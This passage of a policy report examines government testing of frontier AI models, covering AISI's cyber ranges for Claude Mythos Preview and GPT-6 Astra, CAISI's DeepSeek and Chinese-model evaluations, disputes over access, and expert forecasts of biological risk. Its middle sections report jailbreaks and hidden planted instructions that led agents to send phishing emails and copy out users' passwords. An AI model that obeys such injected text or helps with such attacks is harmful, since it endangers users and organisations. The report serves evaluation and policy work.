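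AISI aims to report its findings to the developer before launch, in time to strengthen the safeguards. It does not certify models as safe, because it considers the science too immature. Its findings are not binding, as Raconteur points out, so the company decides whether to launch. Results are published last, if at all. Some are commercially sensitive and others could help an attacker, so outsiders see only part of the evidence that officials and companies have.

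### The first tests

In June 2023, the British department responsible for AI employed one AI researcher, the chair of the new testing effort later recalled. Much of the early work went into preparing for the AI summit at Bletchley Park that November, when the government set up the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave the institute's purpose as ensuring that Britain and the world were "not caught off guard" by advances in AI. The institute had begun testing models before release by February 2024, and in April it agreed to test models jointly with its American counterpart. By May, it had more than 30 technical staff.

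The two institutes published their first joint report on 19 November 2024, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model matched and sometimes exceeded human experts on some biological research tasks when it had suitable software tools, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*. Testers could also defeat its safeguards in most cases with methods that were already public. AISI noted that other companies' models had the same weakness. The second report, on OpenAI's o1, followed on 18 December. Raconteur describes o1 as comparable overall to OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o but worse at general reasoning and coding.

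The institutes called their findings preliminary in both reports because they had limited time and resources, which also limits how fully testers can draw out a model's capabilities. Neither report delayed a launch. The report on Anthropic's model came out about four weeks after the model's release, and the report on OpenAI's o1 came out about two weeks after. Customers and legislators, unlike the companies, could not learn of problems before release.

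### Shorter testing windows

The time allowed for testing then became a separate dispute. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers just days to assess its latest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. Testers reportedly had six months with GPT-4, while some had less than a week with o3. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Its head of safety systems said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

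OpenAI's reply is reasonable for question sets, which software can run overnight, but less convincing for expert red-teaming and elicitation, which depend on people finding out what a new model can do. By AISI's estimates, a few days is enough only for the light tier, and that doesn't include checking and reporting. METR, which tested o3 before its release, also said it had relatively little time.

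### The claims about Claude Mythos Preview

The best-known government test so far concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic said the model was too dangerous for general release because it could find and exploit software flaws. The company gave selected partners access and launched Project Glasswing, an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. The model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

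Critics suspected marketing, since calling a product too powerful to sell also advertises its power, and outsiders could not use the model to check. *That Mythos moment*, an account by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, explains that governments wanted independent verification. AISI was well placed to provide it because it had early access to Mythos Preview and had tracked the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023, so it could compare the new model with older ones.

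AISI published its results on 13 April, six days after the model was announced. The date testing began is not public, so it is unknown how long the whole study took.

### The 32-step network

AISI's main test was a cyber range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from initial exploration to full takeover. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack. The testers gave the model access to the network, told it to attack, and let it use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) on each attempt.

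Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the 32-step attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It finished an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag challenges. No model had solved any at that level before April 2025.

A single success shows that the model can complete the task, but ten attempts are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. It succeeded in 3 of 10, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%. The results are also limited evidence that it outperforms Opus 4.6, which completed none of its 10 attempts. If both models had a true success rate of 15%, a gap of at least three completions would still occur about 11% of the time.

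Most of Mythos Preview's lead in average steps comes from its three complete attempts. These account for 96 of roughly 220 steps, so the other seven attempts averaged about 18, only slightly above the average for its predecessor, Opus 4.6. An attacker who can try again would care mostly about the occasional complete success. If the true success rate is 30%, three independent attempts would give about a 66% chance of at least one success.

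However, a real attacker might not get three attempts. The simulated network had no defenders and lacked protective software that companies often use, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but said it could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

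A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack that involves industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete it, but AISI warned that the model got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the test showed little about its ability to attack the equipment. AISI also noted that the model was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens and would probably have done better with more.

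### The May retest and the remaining doubts

A month later, AISI published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The increase on The Last Ones could easily be chance, since two versions that both had a true success rate of 45% would differ by three or more completions about 26% of the time. The Cooling Tower result is more informative because it overturned a null result after only a month, although the earlier version may not have been much worse. If AISI had also given that version ten attempts, ten failures would still have been compatible with a true success rate of up to 31%.

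By then, AISI had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, like Mythos Preview, could complete one of its ranges. The institute estimated in November 2025 that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, then cut the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. Both new models exceeded even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, though it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

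Sceptics argued that Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. According to Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, they reasoned that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This is a good argument against treating Mythos Preview as a category of its own, but weaker evidence that either model is harmless. Attackers need time to adopt a new tool, and a few weeks without a catastrophe may reflect OpenAI's safeguards as much as the model's limits.

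The April result also led to opposite headlines. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* emphasized the three complete attacks. Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, considered the question unresolved because AISI could not say whether the model threatened well-defended systems. Both accounts are accurate, but they answer different questions, and a bank's security chief would be more interested in the second.

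AISI's test also did not cover Anthropic's most striking claim, that Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. The ranges contained simulated networks, and AISI listed tracking AI-assisted searches for flaws in real systems as future work. AISI confirmed that the model was better at cyberattacks than earlier models, which made the claim more plausible, but officials still had to rely on Anthropic and its partners for the number of serious flaws it had found.

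### What officials and banks did

Soon after Anthropic announced the claim about software flaws, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street banks about it, according to CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*. Some banks were among the partners that Anthropic allowed to use Mythos Preview, and in June the company added another 150 organisations.

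On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on testing new models. Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026) traces the order to concerns about Mythos. These accounts attribute both the meeting and the order to the company's announcement, so neither seems to be an instrumental use of AISI's test. The test may still have made the concern harder to dismiss as marketing, which would be conceptual use in Weiss's terms.

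The order invites companies to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, and companies pushed for 14. The length of access affects what kind of evidence officials can get. By AISI's estimates, 14 days is enough for automated tests and a standard assessment, and 30 days might allow full expert red-teaming. Even 90 days would be too short for a laboratory trial like Active Site's.

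The order also told intelligence and security agencies to create a classified benchmark for deciding which models qualify. Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to train a model for the test, but it prevents outsiders from judging whether a result is conclusive. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House had finished the framework on time. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, supported the order overall but worried that so much discretion would let the government punish companies it was in conflict with. Anthropic was then in a legal dispute with the Pentagon.

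In Britain, AISI used the April result to repeat standard security advice, such as installing updates promptly and controlling who has access to systems. It also concluded that networks without defences would soon be too easy a test to distinguish the best models from one another. The UK government says in its *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* that it uses the institute's findings in policy decisions and in its dealings with AI companies and national security partners.

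### Who can delay a launch

A company can delay its own launch, as Anthropic did by withholding Mythos Preview from the public, but AISI can't delay one. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power even to demand a model for testing, and that changing this would take legislation. The most AISI can do is tell a developer about a problem and hope the developer fixes it.

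The American order does not create a power to delay launches either, and it states that nothing in its section on new models authorises mandatory licensing or pre-clearance. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, called the order a step in the right direction but wanted the government to be able to block dangerous releases. In practice, the administration already had considerable influence over who could use a new model. Earlier in 2026, it had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the government was dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

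The European Commission has the strongest formal powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. It can demand access to a model to evaluate it, fine the developer, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have announced any such evaluation. Its powers apply to the European market, so they would not stop a developer from launching a model elsewhere first. A voluntary EU code of practice calls for companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access before release, but leaves open what that means.

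### The dispute over British access

AISI's reliance on goodwill became a problem in September 2026. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had not received Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, which only certain American organisations could use. He said AISI still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

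On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British testers until the US government had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. An American official said the aim was to secure US systems first and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, while the British government played down its effect. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* reported that neither company immediately replied to questions.

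The American position has some logic, because a model that can find unknown flaws in software endangers anyone who has not yet fixed them, and each additional organisation with access is another place from which the model could leak. But if British testers had to wait for an American review lasting up to 30 days, they might get the model too close to its launch to do more than light testing. Two days before Politico's report, both companies had launched new models, including Claude Opus 5.5. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

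The administration then changed its mind. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cited a Telegraph report of 11 October that American companies could again give AISI early access. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change, and said the next day that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express, so his statement did not establish whether AISI had received the Anthropic model it had missed.

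Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. But he was very confident that AISI could test the latest models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is longer than AISI's standard test takes. A similar interruption could therefore cause the institute to miss an entire pre-release test.

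The institute also paused its riskiest cyber tests after an incident in summer 2026 and had resumed most testing by October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### A network with defences

On 1 December 2026, AISI returned to the question the Mythos test had left open by publishing results from "Zero Energy", a simulated company network with many of the protections the earlier ranges lacked. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours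 and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. Such a test can still separate new models from old ones, but it can rank the best models only by how much time and money they need to succeed. AISI plans to run the test on other companies' models.

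The institute described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the two models can do. That is reasonable, since better tools, a larger budget or a human helper might improve their results. However, the models could do worse against real companies, because several features of the test made the attack easier. Automated protection was running, but no security team was watching for intrusions or responding to them. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and one Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

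The network was also unusually small and entirely on the company's own premises, whereas most organisations now use cloud services. These differences could have made it easier or harder to attack than a typical company's network. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

Britain's NCSC responded to this result by telling organisations to revisit their risk assessments. In a post accompanying AISI's report, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, called the result a significant step up and said that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". He also cautioned that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. The day before publication, Prime Minister Andy Burnham had said that AI had reached a "tipping point" and promised to put the subject at the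 top of the agenda when Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. Ministers may have known the result by then, but it is unclear whether it influenced him.

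## Government tests of models already public

A government can test a closed model only with its developer's cooperation, as the dispute over British access showed. It can run an open-weight model on its own computers without the developer's permission, though usually only after release.

Experts dispute how far the best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones, and how safe they are to use. Most of the strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies, while the leading closed models are American. Several policy choices depend on the answers. The United States has to decide whether to tighten or relax its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. Government agencies have to decide whether their staff and contractors may use Chinese models. A 2024 US report recommended monitoring open-weight models instead of restricting them. Legislators considering rules on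 these models need to know how soon a dangerous ability will become available without safeguards.

### The American evaluation of DeepSeek

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of Britain's AISI, to evaluate leading Chinese models. About ten weeks later, on 30 September, CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek: R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The newest models, GPT-5 and V3.1, had come out in August.

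CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it built with universities and other agencies. The best American model beat V3.1 on almost all capability tests. Its lead was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where it solved over 20% more. CAISI also reported that one American model performed about as well as V3.1 and cost 35% less on average.

The security gaps were much wider. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. When CAISI hid malicious instructions in the material that agents worked on, agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents based on leading American models. In the simulation, agents that followed the instructions sent phishing emails and copied out users' passwords. CAISI also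 found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

The jailbreak gap is too large to be due to chance. It matters most to an agency or company that wants to build a product on DeepSeek, because customers could misuse the product. It matters less for judging what a determined attacker could do with the downloaded model, because the attacker can remove the safeguards.

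### The charge that politics shaped the test

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, presented the results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". He said they showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) drew attention to the word "adversary". The order supports the suspicion that the government had already chosen its policy, because it classed Chinese systems as those of an adversary before CAISI had tested them and told CAISI to look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in them.

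Critics also questioned the comparisons. Winsome Marketing, a marketing agency, argued on its blog that CAISI's choice of benchmarks, weights and American models shaped its conclusions. Hansen (2025), a reporter at the government technology site MeriTalk, noted that CAISI had left out xAI's Grok, which had been found to produce misinformation and hateful language. Including Grok could have changed the comparison on misleading narratives.

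In CAISI's own figures, the American lead over DeepSeek depended heavily on which American model was compared. In December 2025, CAISI published scores for the DeepSeek models and three of the American ones on eight benchmarks. The best American score was about 1 point above V3.1's on one general knowledge test, but more than 33 points above it on one cyber test. OpenAI's gpt-oss, the only open-weight American model in the comparison, beat V3.1 on the two cyber tests and lost on the other six. American dominance was therefore a fair description of the closed models, but an official choosing an open-weight model to run on government computers would have found the American and Chinese options much more evenly matched.

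CAISI does not seem to have answered the charge directly. Its closest reply came in May 2026, when it said it had committed to its benchmarks in advance rather than picking them by their results. This addresses the suspicion of cherry-picking, but not the complaint that someone has to decide which abilities to test.

A better defence is that CAISI later published results that did not suit Lutnick's message. The May report found that DeepSeek's newest model was cheaper than a comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks. In July, CAISI found that none of the public hijacking attacks it tried worked on a model from Z.ai, another Chinese company. Britain's institute reached an estimate of that model's cyber ability similar to CAISI's. Politics seems to have influenced the question and the press release more than the measurements.

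### Later evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI continued to test new Chinese models, usually within about a month of their release.

| Model and developer | Released | Results published | Main conclusion on capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | Below GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on cyber and software tasks |
| V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 24 April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | Similar to GPT-5, about 8 months behind |
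| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2, about 6 months behind |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI), with Britain's institute | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | Well below the leading models on cyber tasks |

Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at the time, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. It was heavily censored in Chinese and much less so in English. A month after its release, it had a tenth as many downloads from the main model-sharing site as DeepSeek R1 had at the same point.

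The results for V4 Pro show how much better a model can look on tests its developer chose. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro was about level with American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, some of which were private, it was eight months behind. A developer can train a model for public tests, even unintentionally. V4 Pro matched the best American model, GPT-5.5, on one set of competition mathematics problems (96% each), but scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a private software test.

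CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of the ten tasks that required developing a working software exploit. The model also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. CAISI finished the assessment on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release, and published it nine days later.

For that comparison, CAISI tested the models as people would normally use them, running the American models with their developers' extra filters and the Chinese models without any, as downloaded. An agency that added its own filters to GLM-5.2 might get safer results. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's R1-0528 also differed on hijacking, so country of origin did not predict the outcome, which is a reason for agencies to test each model separately before procuring it.

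### The British estimate for cyber tasks

In July 2026, about a month after GLM-5.2's release, UK AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public estimate of how long defenders have before the cyber abilities of today's closed models become available without safeguards. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like leading closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. UK AISI's internal tests had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It has not published those results in detail, so outsiders cannot check how comparable the two estimates are.

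The institute gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, ranging from work for a technical person with little cyber knowledge to work for an expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. The institute also ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated network from the Mythos test. GLM-5.2 got only as far on it as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier.

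V4 Pro did worse on the simulated network than the headline range implies. It scored below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leader in cyber ability even at release, so its lag on that test was more than seven months. However, a full run cost an estimated $1.19 with V4 Pro and about $85 with either Opus model. An attacker could make roughly 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus, which partly makes up for its lower success rate on tasks it can sometimes complete.

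UK AISI tested only cyber ability and warned against applying its figure to other abilities. A model's strengths depend on what its developer trained it to do, so it can be close to the best models in one field and far behind in another. For example, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was comparable to a model from February 2026 in cyber ability, but to one from December 2025 overall. Even UK AISI's two cyber tests gave different results, and the institute could not tell whether models got stuck on the simulated network because they lacked cyber skill or could not sustain a long plan.

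The estimate is also a poor basis for predicting when open models will match Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, whose abilities had jumped in April. The lag measures how long ago closed models were as good as today's open ones. The institute said its result did not predict how long open models will take to match today's closed models.

Some evidence arrived within days. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed the network The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps in April, so K3 was about five months behind by average progress. It was only about three months behind by first completion, which Mythos Preview had been the first to achieve. With one success in ten attempts, K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1%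 to about 45%.

### How to calculate a lag in months

To state a lag in months, researchers first score many models on one scale and then find the date when the leading closed model had the score that the open model has now. CAISI's scale comes from item response theory, a method that educational testers use to compare students who sat different exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

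p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the full set of results. It then rescales the abilities so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

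CAISI matched DeepSeek's V4 Pro with GPT-5, which came out about eight months earlier. The margin of error on V4 Pro's score was 28 points, or only about two weeks of progress at the rate the best American score rose between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 (roughly 54 points a month). That margin covers only the tasks CAISI used. Switching to DeepSeek's preferred benchmarks changed the estimated lag by six months.

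The choice of benchmarks also affects comparisons over time. CAISI's May suite included an abstract reasoning test on which V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. The July assessment of GLM-5.2 lists no test of that kind. The apparent improvement from eight months to six is therefore based partly on different tests.

### Why Epoch AI's estimate is shorter

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on its benchmark index was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Those two models came out more than eight months apart, so four months looks surprisingly short. Most of the benchmarks in the index are unrelated to cyberattacks.

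The way Epoch matches models and dates explains much of this. It counts an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model is significantly better. When Epoch instead required the open model to score higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

Epoch also measures a model's lag from a later date than the two governments do. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index, between GPT-5's 150.0 and the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The governments would count from GPT-5's release in August 2025, which puts K2.6 more than eight months behind when it came out. Epoch counts from the last day on which GPT-5 was still the best model. Gemini 3 Pro overtook GPT-5 on 18 November, which puts K2.6 five months behind.

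In another respect, Epoch's method makes open models look further behind. It averages the lag over every day of the period, including weeks when closed models improve and no better open model appears. The governments calculate the lag as of the day an open model is released, when it is shortest.

Epoch AI says its estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones and companies do not always release their best closed models. Epoch's results also vary. Its *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of whether models understand photographs of furniture being assembled.

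GLM-5.2 is a useful test case because several groups scored it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates the model's score from an index by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis.

| Source and measure | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Approximate lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Z.ai's own claim about coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| yaroslavvb, general index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
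| UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, cyber ability | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| UK AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The sources also disagree about the trend. The British institute found that open models' lag in cyber abilities had narrowed since 2025. Epoch found that their general lag had grown slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Both could be right, since they cover different abilities and periods, but people can cite a reputable source to argue either that open models are catching up or that they are falling behind.

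### What officials did with the results

Lutnick's use of the DeepSeek evaluation was tactical, in Weiss's terms, because he cited it to support a position that American politicians already held. Members of Congress introduced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act in February 2025, more than seven months before CAISI published anything on DeepSeek. The evaluation can't have prompted the bill, but it gave supporters of such bans better evidence, particularly on hijacking.

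Officials treated the Kimi K3 results in much the same way, with Lutnick again declaring that American AI was dominant. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, which means training its own model on their answers. The Decoder connected this accusation to K3's weak results on cyber exploits.

The K3 assessment was unusual because it came out four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights, early enough to inform a decision that nobody can reverse. The two institutes found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, and that it could sometimes take over a small, poorly defended network. Moonshot released the weights anyway, TechInformed reports.

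Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had already urged organisations to improve their basic security, and AISI cited its own estimate in support of that advice. News outlets reported the narrowing lag, including Semafor in *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). None of the evaluations appears to have led to a new export control, procurement rule or law on open weights.

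### Can a lag settle the dispute over export controls?

Supporters of the chip controls can cite CAISI's figure of an eight-month lag as a sign that Chinese companies cannot keep up without the best chips, while opponents can cite the British figure of four months as a sign that the controls have failed. Agreeing on one number would not end the argument, because each side could explain any lag in this range. If the lag were six months, supporters could say the controls caused the delay, and opponents could say Chinese companies need only six months to get around them.

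The policy decision depends on how much the controls increase the lag of Chinese models. If those models are six months behind, the controls may have added four months, if the lag would otherwise have been two, or nothing, if it would have been six anyway. None of these studies estimates the lag without controls, so their results can't be used to distinguish the two cases. As in the value-of-information example, a result that both sides expected has almost no value for the decision, however accurately researchers measure it.

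Data on computing power are more direct evidence, but they don't settle the question either. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about a tenth of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-5, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored about 2 points lower on the index. Supporters of the controls could cite how little computing power Moonshot used, while opponents could cite how close K2.5 came to GPT-5 despite that.

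The two sides could make progress by finding out how Chinese developers keep up. If these developers rely heavily on distillation, a short lag is weak evidence that chips don't matter, and restricting access to American models might slow them more than restricting chips. If they have found cheaper ways to train, tighter chip controls would probably delay them less than supporters hope. A study for this decision would compare what Chinese developers could train with different supplies of chips, and both sides would have to say beforehand how many months of delay would justify the controls.

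## Expert forecasts and opinion polls

Officials sometimes have to decide before anyone can measure the facts they need. No experiment can find the chance that AI will help cause an epidemic in 2028, and even Active Site's trial of a much narrower question took more than a year, including preparation. Researchers can instead ask experts to estimate how probable a harm is, which gives officials the kind of starting figure that the earlier value-of-information example assumed. Researchers can also poll voters on which policies they support. Legislators care about the results, although public support isn't evidence that a policy would work.

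### A forecast of biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that collects predictions on policy questions, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments for *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. More than half of the experts knew both biosecurity and laboratory work. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to a TIME article republished by Wish Pittsburgh. The institute released the results in July 2025, about seven months after the survey began.

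The median expert estimated a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The institute then asked for the same estimate in 13 hypothetical cases, each assuming that AI had reached a given level of ability by early 2026. In one case, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the set of troubleshooting questions that AI companies also use. The median expert's estimate for that case was 1.5%, and the generalists gave similar answers. That increase of 1.2 percentage points means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year, so officials would have good reason to act on the estimate if they trusted it.

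Most of the experts thought AI would reach the listed abilities between 2030 and 2040. But OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, two months after the survey ended, already matched a team of top virologists on the test. The institute established this with SecureBio and published the result with the forecasts about three months after o3's release. The institute thought AI had probably also reached another listed ability, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

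A forecaster might put the risk at 0.3% overall and at 1.5% if AI has a certain ability. To be consistent, the forecaster must give that ability at most a 20% chance (0.3 ÷ 1.5), and should raise the overall estimate to about 1.5% on learning that AI already has it. An official could therefore conclude from the study that the risk was already five times the baseline.

There are reasons to doubt that reading. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus, slightly below the figure for a high score on a written test. The difference may be noise, but one would expect a real ability to make viruses to worry experts far more than a test score. Perhaps they treated the score as a sign of rapid AI progress in general, or perhaps people cannot distinguish finely between such small probabilities. Nobody will be able to check the estimates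 soon either, because at 0.3% a year such an epidemic would occur about once in 330 years.

The experts also estimated how much safeguards would help. In the influenza case, their median estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. That would remove almost nine-tenths of the added risk. The fuller description of the AI measures also requires the most capable models to be closed, so the 0.4% is not an estimate of what screening could achieve if companies kept releasing such models with open weights. The estimate also rests on opinion, since nobody had tested the measures in combination.

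### Predicting the Active Site trial

In August 2025, Active Site asked the Forecasting Research Institute to survey forecasters about its laboratory trial of novices before anyone knew the outcome. This time the researchers could check some of the answers, because the trial would soon produce a result. Parry and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Three months later, they surveyed the same people again after showing them the result, and 65 of the 77 responded.

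The forecasters predicted what share of the novices would complete all three core tasks. The superforecasters came closest, and the virologists were furthest off:

| | Internet only | Internet and models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters' median forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Actual success rate | 6.6% | 5.2% |

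Only 17 virologists gave forecasts, and none of the differences between the three groups was statistically significant, so the results are weak evidence that laboratory experience makes people worse at predicting how beginners will do. If it does, the reason may be that virologists have forgotten how hard the work was to learn. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasts, the groups kept the same order in more than 75% of the samples, which leaves a fair chance that another panel would rank differently.

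The earlier expert panel underestimated how soon AI would match virologists on a written test, while the later one overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory. Officials therefore can't correct expert forecasts by assuming that experts always underestimate AI. Both errors are consistent with the gap between written and laboratory results in the trials.

The later panel's starting estimate also casts doubt on the earlier study's fivefold increase. By the time of the later survey, o3 had already matched the virologists, yet the median forecaster put the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, the same as the earlier baseline. The later definition was even slightly broader, since it included outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage without killing 100,000 people. The two panels had different members, and some of the later forecasters may have expected new safeguards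 to offset the new ability. Still, people's answers about a hypothetical breakthrough seem to be a poor guide to what forecasters say once it has happened.

### Did the result bring the forecasters together?

After learning the result, 26 forecasters lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also report that the middle half of the risk estimates covered a much narrower range than before.

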